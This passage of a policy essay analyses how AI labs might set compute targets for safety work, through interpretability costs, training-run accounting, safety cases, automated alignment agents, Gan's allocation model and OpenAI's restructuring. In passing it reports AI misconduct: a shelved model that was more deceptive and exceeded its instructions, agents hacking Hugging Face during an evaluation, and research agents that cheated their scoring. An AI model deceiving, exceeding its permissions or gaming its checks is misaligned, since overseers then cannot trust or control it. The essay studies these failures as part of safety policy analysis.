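The best published figure comes from interpretability. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features that people may be able to interpret, such as one that responds to idioms. Building them took about 15 percent as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, according to *Gemma Scope* (2024).

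That ratio depends on the choice of model. The technical paper by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), also titled *Gemma Scope*, puts the same work at over 20 percent of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has historically used about 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT, so the same work would have come to roughly 0.2 percent of GPT-4's training compute. The 15 percent figure also leaves out the compute that a larger model used to generate training material for Gemma 2 9B, and counting it as part of the 9B model's training would lower the ratio.

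The cost of this work also doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of training a model. Lieberum and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 4 to 16 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the autoencoder's size, not on the Gemma model it examined. If a lab trained a model of the same shape on twice as much text, a spending target tied to the run would double, but an identical set of autoencoders would cost the same.

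Fifteen percent of a final run would have been about 1.4 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. To reach Anthropic's 6 percent, a lab would need four projects of this size for every model, and it might not want four of the same kind. When Google DeepMind released a second set of these tools for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, the team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research" on them. A ratio based on the cost of one method can therefore stay in place after researchers have lost interest in that method.

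The other published estimate is for monitoring during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the lab rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its stronger models, and estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors. The percentage varies a lot between workloads. If a run takes 10 units of compute, 6 of which the model uses to attempt tasks with tools, monitoring takes about 1.2 units, or 12 percent of the run. If monitoring counts as safety spending, a lab with a target ratio of 0.12 would meet it without testing the model or studying its inner workings.

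Labs rarely publish how much compute they use for pre-release testing. Anyone who proposes a ratio today therefore has to rely on two figures from different companies, one from an interpretability project and the other an estimate for monitoring.

### Where does a run begin and end?

A base model now goes through repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, and each round can produce a new product. Suppose the invented lab spends 10 units on a base model and then 2 units on each of three rounds, releasing a model after each. With a ratio of 0.5, if the lab counts only new compute, it must do 6, 1 and 1 units of safety work for the three releases, a total of 8. If it counts everything that went into each model, the same training requires 6, 7 and 8 units, a total of 21.

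Counting only new compute seems too lenient. OpenAI's o-series models, which were trained to reason at length before answering, were a large step in ability. Yet Epoch AI assumed that each took only 1 to 30 percent as much compute to train as its base model. Including the base model's compute counts the same compute again with every update, even minor ones.

A model that is never released is a harder case. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its instructions. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. If a spending target had to be met only before release, OpenAI would not have to spend anything on safety for the shelved model, although its failures are what safety researchers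 would most want to study before the next round of training.

The start of a run is no clearer. Epoch's figures for final runs exclude preparatory trial runs and synthetic data generation. The AI Futures Project warns that, during a pause, companies could generate data early and train on it later. They could do the same before registering a run, which would make the run appear smaller.

Distillation, training one model on another's output, shrinks the base further. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax's own runs would include only the compute it used to train on those exchanges, not the compute used to develop Claude.

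Even without distillation, a newer model can need a smaller run. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, so a per-run target would have required less safety work on GPT-5, even though it was OpenAI's new flagship. A lab might also train many small models, each with a target too small for a serious experiment. It could pool those amounts, but the safety compute would then no longer be tied to the model that creates the risk.

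The most serious problem is timing, because a lab's own staff and systems use a model before the public does. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. That same month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. A target due at release would have been too late in both cases. The obvious fix is to split the target into parts due at the start of training, before internal use and before release. The lab would have to base the early parts on its planned compute, since the final amount would not yet be known.

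### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws already base developers' duties on the compute used to train a model. The EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, unless the developer shows otherwise. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26, and California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. Developers above these thresholds must take steps such as assessing risks and publishing how they manage them, but the laws don't require them to spend a minimum amount of compute on this work.

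As a lab grows, a fixed sum shrinks relative to its budget until it hardly matters, while a fixed compute threshold covers more and more of its training runs. If chips reach 30 percent of their peak speed, the 100,000 H100s that OpenAI had at the end of 2023 would have needed almost four days for 10^25 operations. The 1.7 million it had at the end of 2025 would need about five and a half hours for 10^25 and a little over two days for 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, from 2024, already took between 1 and 5 times 10^25 operations. As crossing a threshold becomes routine for big labs, regulators have to keep raising it if they want it to single out the largest runs.

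Neither law fully solves the problem of internal use. OpenAI's governance framework for complying with the European and Californian rules applies to its released models. It extends to models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

Labs' policies once required safety tests at multiples of earlier compute instead of at a fixed threshold. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute rose fourfold, and at least every three months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, required them at every doubling. Effective compute adjusts for better training methods, so a run that gets twice as much from each operation counts double. That helps with a model like GPT-5, whose smaller training run would otherwise look like a step back.

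If effective compute grows from C(0) to C(1) and the trigger is a multiple m, the number of checks is

n = log(C(1) ÷ C(0)) ÷ log(m)

rounded down. A hundredfold increase leads to three checks with a multiple of four and six with a multiple of two, but only one with a single fixed threshold that the lab crosses along the way. Multiples therefore keep up with growth without anyone revising them. They fix when a lab has to test, as did the other early policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes, which typically called for tests during training and before and after deployment. A lab could still pass each check with a brief and cheap round of tests.

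### A condition instead of a quantity

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This rule would also apply to individual runs, but it does not set a spending amount. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

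卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the process would work. The team behind a run argues that its training methods, containment of the model and monitoring are good enough. A colleague from outside that work then writes a dissent looking for weaknesses in the argument, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. A newly discovered security flaw that undermines the case would also pause the runs that depend on that case.

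The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* points out, and not deployment inside or outside the company. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. These reviews deal with the timing problem better than a ratio due at release.

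A condition, unlike a ratio, adjusts to the model. If a large run produces a model that behaves well in every test, the lab can meet the condition with little spending. A small run that produces a deceptive model may need months of work, and a ratio of 0.3 would let the lab stop long before it had fixed anything. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about constant compute shares, which gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, although time is worth more later, when the risk is higher and AI can help with safety research.

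But somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough, and at OpenAI that is the company's own leadership, which also wants the model. Under the risk ceiling that the AI Futures Project prefers, outside assessors would decide instead. The group's example of a ceiling is about a 1 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover per company per month. For comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The 1 percent figure rests on guesses about how fast AI will improve and how hard it is to control, and the group expects companies to press assessors for favorable estimates.

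Safety conditions can still delay a training run. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its latest model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and its chief executive said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. A ratio would have based the amount of safety work on the size of a run that hadn't started.

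Setting a condition on each training run is a weak way to support research that no single run needs. A safety case gives a lab reason to make its next model look safe enough, and the AI Futures Project doubts that this would adequately encourage long-term work on alignment. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment team had four years to work out how to control systems much more capable than today's, but such research would add little to the case for any one run. A ratio tied to each run has the same weakness if the safety compute has to be spent on that run's model.

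## Should safety compute grow in step with total compute?

A percentage target beats a fixed sum only if the need for safety work rises with a lab's compute, and people disagree about whether it does. Some expect it to, because stronger models take more study and because a lab can now use compute to supply research labor. Others think safety research is short of ideas and skilled people, so a lab that doubles its safety team's compute will learn only a little more.

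### Turning compute into research labor

Some safety costs rise with model size, because researchers study a model by running it and a larger model costs more to run. According to the AI Futures Project, some safety research also needs a lot of compute, either in advance to do the science or while a finished model runs, for better monitoring. Other costs don't rise with training compute. Google DeepMind's interpretability tools for Gemma, for example, would have cost the same if the company had trained the model on twice as much text.

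The other part concerns labor. Jan Leike's plan for OpenAI's 20 percent depended on AI systems that could do alignment research, and two experiments from 2026 show how much progress such systems have made.

The first used the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's judgments, which stands in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and closed 97 percent. They cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. However, both models in the test were small, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results "vanished in production".

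In the second, broader experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on ten known faults of AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and earlier results, propose a training method, and write it up before seeing any score. After another AI system checked the code for cheating, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result.

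The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves. If a model passes 60 percent of a test before training and 80 percent after, the method scores 50 percent. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains carried over to a test the agents never saw and to larger models. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours, to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

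The agents were also cheap. Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour for a researcher and about $4 an hour to run an agent. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and training 150 candidate methods would take another 75 hours on one chip, adding a few hundred dollars at most. A lab could therefore run a whole search for about the price of one human idea, which took a researcher up to eight hours and cost up to $1,200.

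### Where people still set the limit

At that price, a lab would run out of suitable problems long before it ran out of compute. Anthropic's safety research used roughly $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026, by the earlier estimate. At $4 an hour, that would pay for 90 million agent-hours, or about 20,000 agents working around the clock for those six months. The main searches on all ten faults took at most 2,400 agent-hours. Agents that train large models would cost far more, but the gap is wide enough to cover a large increase in cost.

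The limit is the number of problems that can be scored reliably. All ten faults already had public tests, and Anthropic notes that most of today's alignment research, unlike the weak-supervision problem, can't be graded by its outcome. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that people choose or build the tests and agents search for promising methods, which people then refine.

People seem to matter most at the first of these stages. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how people direct research agents that create new benchmarks, and found that humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. At a later stage, Chen and colleagues found that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. Both results make sense if human ideas matter a lot before a test exists and much less afterwards.

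Agents also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, and others hid a step that broke the rules. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports that current agents are not good enough at finding such hacks, so a lab can't yet leave all the checking to them.

The problem is worse for research that nobody knows how to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a program in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. The final product is an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (secretly working against its developers), which can't easily be checked against a right answer. As Chen and colleagues describe the argument, human judgment of such work is flawed, so people can miss an automated researcher's mistakes. The plan also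 requires the first agent to be trustworthy. A lab that uses ten times more compute on this kind of research may get ten times more text to review without getting a better estimate.

The evidence therefore supports the first answer for faults that people can measure and the second for faults they can't. But the experiments on measurable faults used so little compute that they don't show that a lab needs to devote a growing share of its compute to safety.

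### Gan's model, step by step

In a preprint from November 2026, Gan examines this question by modeling a lab that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. The lab's total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and there is a 75 percent chance that people lose control of AI on the way. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and treats 75 percent as the top of a range.

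The danger rises with capability. Part of it builds up each month a lab spends at a dangerous level, and part comes from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers all later danger proportionally. At the starting allocation, one month of research cuts the danger in every later month by about 8 percent.

How fast knowledge grows depends on safety's share of compute:

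speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety's share ÷ 5%)

Half of learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the lab learns from models it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so quadrupling safety's share of compute only doubles it. Raising that share from 5 to 10 percent multiplies this half by √2, or about 1.41, which speeds up learning as a whole by about a fifth.

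Nobody has measured this rule. Gan assumes it and then varies it, which shows how much the disagreement matters. The table shows how much learning speeds up when safety's share rises to 10 percent, and to the 25 percent that the AI Futures Project suggests.

| Assumption | From 5 to 10 percent | From 5 to 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Half of learning needs no dedicated compute (main case) | 21% | 62% |
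| Three quarters needs none | 10% | 31% |
| Nine tenths needs none | 4% | 12% |
| Half needs none, but returns to compute diminish faster | 7% | 19% |

Someone who believes that ideas and people are the limit would choose one of the lower rows.

The rule also makes learning depend on safety's share of compute, whatever the amount. When total compute doubles every six months, a lab that keeps safety at 5 percent has to double its safety compute just as often to keep learning at the same speed. This comes close to assuming that safety compute should grow with the total. The rule may be realistic if the problems get harder as fast as compute grows, but Gan offers no data for this and also tests a version in which the amount matters.

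### Percentages and fixed sums in the model

Gan compares rules that a regulator could set, with a limit on how much customers can lose. In the main case, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. If safety's share of compute is constant and the whole increase comes out of customers' share, that loss allows a safety share of 14.8 percent. Customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent.

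A schedule that puts more compute into safety at the beginning reduces the chance of catastrophe further for the same cost to customers. The best such schedule starts with more than a third of all compute in safety, lowers the share in steps, and returns to 5 percent halfway through the rise in capability. It reduces the chance of catastrophe to 51.0 percent.

Gan doesn't test fixed sums. The results for the two fixed sums in this table are rough calculations with the same equations, in which capability research stays at 50 percent and customers get whatever the safety team doesn't use. Total compute grows from 100 units to 800.

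| Rule | Safety units at the start | Safety units at month 18 | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum of 5 units | 5 | 5 | about 83% |
| 5 percent throughout | 5 | 40 | 75% |
| 14.8 percent throughout | 14.8 | 118 | 57.7% |
| Fixed sum of 36 units | 36 | 36 | about 57% |
| 25.8 percent, then 5 percent from month 12 | 25.8 | 40 | 52.1% |
| Twelve steps, from over a third down to 5 percent | Over 33 | 40 | 51.0% |

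Keeping safety compute at 5 percent of the total as the lab grows, instead of fixing it at 5 units, gains about 8 percentage points. If nine tenths of learning needs no dedicated compute, the gain is less than 2 points. The case for tying safety compute to total compute therefore depends largely on how much of the learning needs dedicated compute, and the experiments with agents don't settle that.

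The fixed sum of 36 units does as well as the constant 14.8 percent. Customers also lose less of their services, about 7 percent instead of 11.5 percent, because they give up compute early, when models are weaker and the same share of the lab's chips is less useful to them. The size and timing of a target can matter more than whether it grows. However, customers would start with 14 units instead of 45, and few companies would accept that.

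Early spending works because three quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months. Stronger models speed up research, so the lab needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the rise in capability and only three to cover the second. Safety research done in those last three months comes too late to protect against much of the danger, while research from the first year reduces the danger throughout them.

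The schedules that do best would be hard to carry out. Under the two-stage rule in the table, a safety team grows from 26 units to 103 in a year and is then cut to 20. The sharp drop makes sense in the model partly because the danger ends at month 18. Gan finds that if the danger continued, safety compute should still fall relative to customers' compute, but more slowly.

These results come from one scenario with assumed inputs. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, a figure also taken from the AI Futures Project's example. Gan calls the link to a pause a modeling choice. If safety research yielded a quarter as much knowledge and the underlying dangers were unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would be 97.9 percent at full speed, and a share of 14.5 percent would lower it only to 96.8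 percent. If the starting risk were 25 percent instead of 75, the constant share would lower it to 16.3 percent and the twelve-step schedule to 13.8 percent.

The model also contains only one lab. Its only allowance for rivals is a 12-month limit on how far the lab may fall behind schedule, and nobody in the model tries to get around the rules. Gan is the sole author and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation and edit the draft, though he reports checking all of its output. Other researchers have had little time to test the results.

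### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

Moving compute from capability research to safety research delays new models by about three days for each percentage point moved, while taking it from customers does not delay them. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, so a unit of compute taken from capability research lowers the danger by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

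The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes. How much they lose depends on whether they could use those chips. Gan puts the dividing line at 63.5 percent of the lab's compute. If customers could use more than that after the 18 months, the compute for safety should come from their share, and if they could use less, some should also come from capability research. If customers could use 95 percent, the best constant rule takes all the added safety compute from them. If they could use 45 percent, the best rule cuts capability research to 40.7 percent, raises safety to 14.3 percent and leaves customers' share unchanged, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54.8 percent.

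A lab that puts more than 64 percent of its compute into capability research should take the extra safety compute from there, however much compute customers could use later, because losing one percentage point of research compute would slow it only a little. Anthropic's figure of at least 66 percent for the first half of 2026 includes internal use and some safety work, so its true share for capability research may be above or below 64 percent.

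A regulator who wants much more safety compute should take some of it from capability research as well as from customers, because each further unit taken from customers hurts them more than the last. In the main scenario, the regulator should start taking compute from capability research when customers have lost about 30 percent of the value of their services.

Fixing the shares in advance can work less well when safety work also makes models more capable. Gan tests whether a regulator can set the shares before knowing how well safety research works, using 13 versions of the technology. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, a fixed rule ends up within 0.3 percentage points of the best available rule. In the other three, each unit of safety compute also counts as a fifth of a unit of capability research, and the fixed rule can be up to 5.9 points worse.

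Safety research that yields capability insights brings better models forward, which makes up for part of what customers lose. A regulator who knew this could require more safety compute for the same loss to customers, while one who didn't would set the share too low. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors estimate how much a company would gain from the capability insights in its safety research, and that the government adjust the minimum accordingly.

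### Is time worth more early or late?

The AI Futures Project objects to capping capability research at a constant share of compute because most of the extra time the cap provides comes while models are still fairly weak, when it is least useful.

In Gan's equations, cutting capability research from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the timeline from 18 months to about 22, but 3.7 of the extra 4.1 months come before the halfway point in capability. The dangerous second half takes 3.3 months instead of 2.9, so the cap adds less than two weeks there.

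This objection applies to a cap on capability research, but not to Gan's early safety spending when customers pay for it, because that spending doesn't delay any model. A government could have a lab spend heavily on safety in the first year and also slow its capability research near the end.

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to slow down. When Gan's best twelve-step schedules cut capability research substantially, they cut it most at the start, because an early delay gives knowledge more time to build up before every later level and prolongs only the safer stages. The AI Futures Project would rather delay at the end. Which is better depends on whether a month of safety research becomes more valuable as AI improves. In Gan's main scenario it doesn't, even though stronger models make capability research ten times faster.

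That contrast looks too sharp. Chen and colleagues' agents did in hours what would have taken people much longer, and better models will probably do more. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive, and spending early is still better. Productivity would have to grow more than 3.2-fold for safety's compute to rise relative to customers', and even that might not be enough. A tenfold rise would pass that threshold, but Gan doesn't report that case. Better agents would help most with faults that have a reliable test. For other faults, the assistants available in the late months would be smarter, but their work would be harder to check.

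The AI Futures Project's own proposal also starts low and rises, from about 5 percent to 25 percent, while Gan's best schedule starts above a third and falls to 5 percent. They differ partly because the AI Futures Project wants to settle the rules before much compute is at stake, while Gan assumes that a regulator can enforce any split from the first day. If the rules took a year to work, Gan's schedule would lose much of its advantage.

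The AI Futures Project also describes an alternative in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group expects this to allow faster progress than its compute minimums at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. One reason it gives to value time at the lower levels is that, if rivals can easily steal a lab's models or train on their output, a lab that stays at a lower level for longer gives them less to copy.

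### How much is worth spending at all

Gan assumes a budget and asks how to use it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones asks how large society's budget should be. He backs up his rough figure of 5 percent of GDP with a model in which people face a single risk of extinction, 1 percent in the main case, at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before.

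Spending is worthwhile only if

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay > 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that a full year of GDP would eliminate, which Jones sets at one half. Willingness to pay is what people would give up to eliminate all of the removable risk, about 60 percent of a year's GDP. The result is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, which is below the threshold, and the right amount to spend would be zero. This is the strongest version of the view that more money buys little, because it would justify no safety spending.

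In Jones's main case, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. These figures do not include any value placed on future generations.

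One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). Jones told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even $310 billion is several times any one lab's compute bill, so the estimate can't be turned into a share for one company.

In Jones's model, growth in compute changes the best amount of safety spending only if it makes AI more dangerous or the spending more effective. Even then, spending doesn't have to rise in proportion. When Jones doubles the risk from 1 to 2 percent, the best amount rises by about half, from 15.8 to 23.2 percent of GDP.

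## Which forms survive a reorganization?

OpenAI closed the team behind its 20 percent promise within a year, and in 2025 it changed its own legal form. A reorganization can end a target even if its formula is sound, so it matters whether the commitment depends on a team, the company as a whole, one legal entity within it, a contract, a charter or a block of shares. A company can close a team quickly and on its own, but it usually needs the other party's consent to end a contract.

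### What five events do to the three forms

The invented lab has 100 units of compute, of which 45 serve customers and 10 go to the final training run. A target of 10 percent of all compute, a fixed sum of 10 units and a run-linked target with a ratio of 1 all start at 10 units. The table shows how many units the lab must devote to safety under each target after each of five events.

| Event | 10 percent of all compute | Fixed sum | Run-linked target |
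|---|---|---|---|
| The lab dissolves the team that receives the compute | 10, with no recipient | 10, with no recipient | 10, with no recipient |
| A group with 300 units of its own buys the lab | 40, or 10 on the old base | 10 | 10 |
| A partner takes over serving customers | 5.5 | 10 | 10 |
| The lab sells its chips and leases them back | 10, or 0 if only owned chips count | 10 | 10 |
| New leaders withdraw the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

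Closing the team doesn't change any of the formulas. A run-linked target has a slight advantage if the lab can't release a model until the safety work is complete, because someone then has to take over the work.

After the merger, a percentage of "our compute" could mean 40 units, almost as much as the lab used for all its research. The new owner would have a strong reason to keep calculating the percentage from the lab's old compute or to drop the promise, but it could leave a fixed sum unchanged. A run-linked target avoids this jump, but some mergers would lower it. If two labs each had a final run of 10 units and together they train a single model with 12, the amount due falls from 20 units to 12.

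SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), an article in the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos. xAI doesn't seem to have had a public target for safety compute that the merger could change. If it had set a target as a percentage of the company's capital spending, that percentage would immediately have applied to spending on rockets and satellites too. One percent of SpaceX's planned investment for 2026 would be $881 million, regardless of how much of that investment went to AI.

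When a partner takes over the customers, the amount the percentage target requires falls by almost half, even though the model has as many users as before. A target set as a percentage of research compute would stay the same. OpenAI could move customers to or from a partner. Its 2025 restructuring ended Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights but let Microsoft keep access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025).

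Leasing chips instead of buying them mostly affects targets set in dollars. Suppose a lab buys chips for $100 million that last five years, and promises 10 percent of its capital spending to safety. It owes $10 million in the first year and nothing in the next four. If it leases the same chips for $25 million a year, it has no capital spending and owes nothing. A target of 10 percent of the compute bill would give safety researchers $2.5 million every year under the lease. A target in chip-hours is the same whether the lab buys or leases, provided it covers leased chips.

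It is also unclear when compute under a long lease becomes the company's own. OpenAI committed to spend a further $250 billion on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Converge Digest. Jan Leike read the 2023 promise as counting compute on order, so the same promise made after that deal would have included a fifth of the contract, or $50 billion. The contract adds nothing to the actual promise because its base date was July 2023.

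### Policies that a company can rewrite alone

No formula prevents leaders, new or existing, from withdrawing a target. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it revised its safety policy in February 2026, under the same chief executive as before. The pledge set a condition rather than an amount of compute or money. It depended only on the company's own policy, so Anthropic could remove it without anyone's permission. The company still postponed a training run over safety concerns later that year, but outsiders could no longer hold it to the pledge.

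A spending target in the same document would have been just as easy to remove, and perhaps more tempting, because a percentage takes chips from other uses every week while a pause pledge requires nothing until it applies. But regular spending creates a staff and projects whose loss people would notice.

Legal penalties make a policy harder to ignore, but they also give a company reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, compares two of the company's policies. The older one, the Preparedness Framework, is voluntary. OpenAI can face penalties under California law for breaking the governance framework it published in May 2026, but that framework omits the older policy's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities. Similarly, a lab that could be fined for missing a 20 percent target for safety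 spending would probably promise 5 percent instead.

### Teams that closed

OpenAI has closed or reorganized at least three teams with safety duties besides Superalignment, and none of them seems to have had a public compute figure. Calcalist reports that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment and AGI Readiness teams (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most work). Mission Alignment had six people and was 16 months old when OpenAI dissolved it on 11 February 2026, according to AI CERTs in *OpenAI Shake-Up Tests Future Of AI Safety Teams*. Its lead, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. By August the chief futurist was leaving, as were the heads of safety and ethics, Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

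People disagree about whether OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had assigned the team's duties to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). It added that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

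The two accounts could describe the same arrangement. If OpenAI had promised the team 5 percent of its compute, the two sides could now disagree about whether anyone was still entitled to it. Unless the promise named a successor to the team, the company could settle the question by reorganizing.

### What the attorneys general secured

Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because the company began as a nonprofit in 2015, and attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its business. After Jennings and Bonta pressed it, the company left the nonprofit in control and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public mission as well as shareholders.

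*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarizes the safety terms, which concern who makes decisions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The nonprofit keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board.

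None of the restructuring terms sets an amount of money or compute for safety research. The fullest text is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which under one of its clauses contains everything the parties agreed. It doesn't include OpenAI's 20 percent promise, so that promise remains what it was before the restructuring, a statement on OpenAI's website that neither attorney general can enforce under the agreement.

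The memorandum gives the nonprofit an open-ended claim on the company's resources. The company must provide, free of charge, whatever staff and services the nonprofit reasonably requires for its mission. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit requires, its board decides. The company can't end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent. The listed examples include research, models and employees but not chips, though the list isn't exhaustive.

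Such a claim needs no base or forecast, so neither growth nor a merger can make it obsolete. But its strength depends on the nonprofit's willingness to ask for resources. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*. A demand for resources would therefore go to a board made up mostly of the people who made it.

Not For Private Gain, written by lawyers and advocates at two organizations, reviewed the terms one by one in September 2026 and found the nonprofit's formal control intact. It also credits the committee with using its powers, because Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. It rates the resources clause "potentially noncompliant", mostly for lack of evidence, since OpenAI hasn't published the agreement and the review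 found no staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The coalition wants OpenAI to publish specific numbers for the support it provides, so that people can track them over time.

One term was easy to check because it had a number and a deadline. Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. The coalition still listed this as open. OpenAI met this requirement on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card* fairly calls this the bare minimum.

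Some of the protection depends on the nonprofit keeping its Class N stock. As long as it holds those shares, it can appoint and remove the company's directors, and the company needs its written approval for a sale or merger. The nonprofit's own board decides whether to give the stock up. The nonprofit must also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. If OpenAI were about to join a larger group, as xAI did, an outside official would at least have time to ask what would happen to its safety commitments.

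The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. No court seems to have tested it yet. Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of unfair business practices and public nuisance, and doesn't mention the memorandum.

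### The foundation's shares and its $25 billion

The restructuring also gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake of about 26 percent in the company. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, valued the stake at approximately $130 billion and announced that the foundation would "initially focus on a $25B commitment". The money is for curing diseases and for AI resilience, which means limiting the risks of AI as well as spreading its benefits. Newsday noted that OpenAI gave no time frame.

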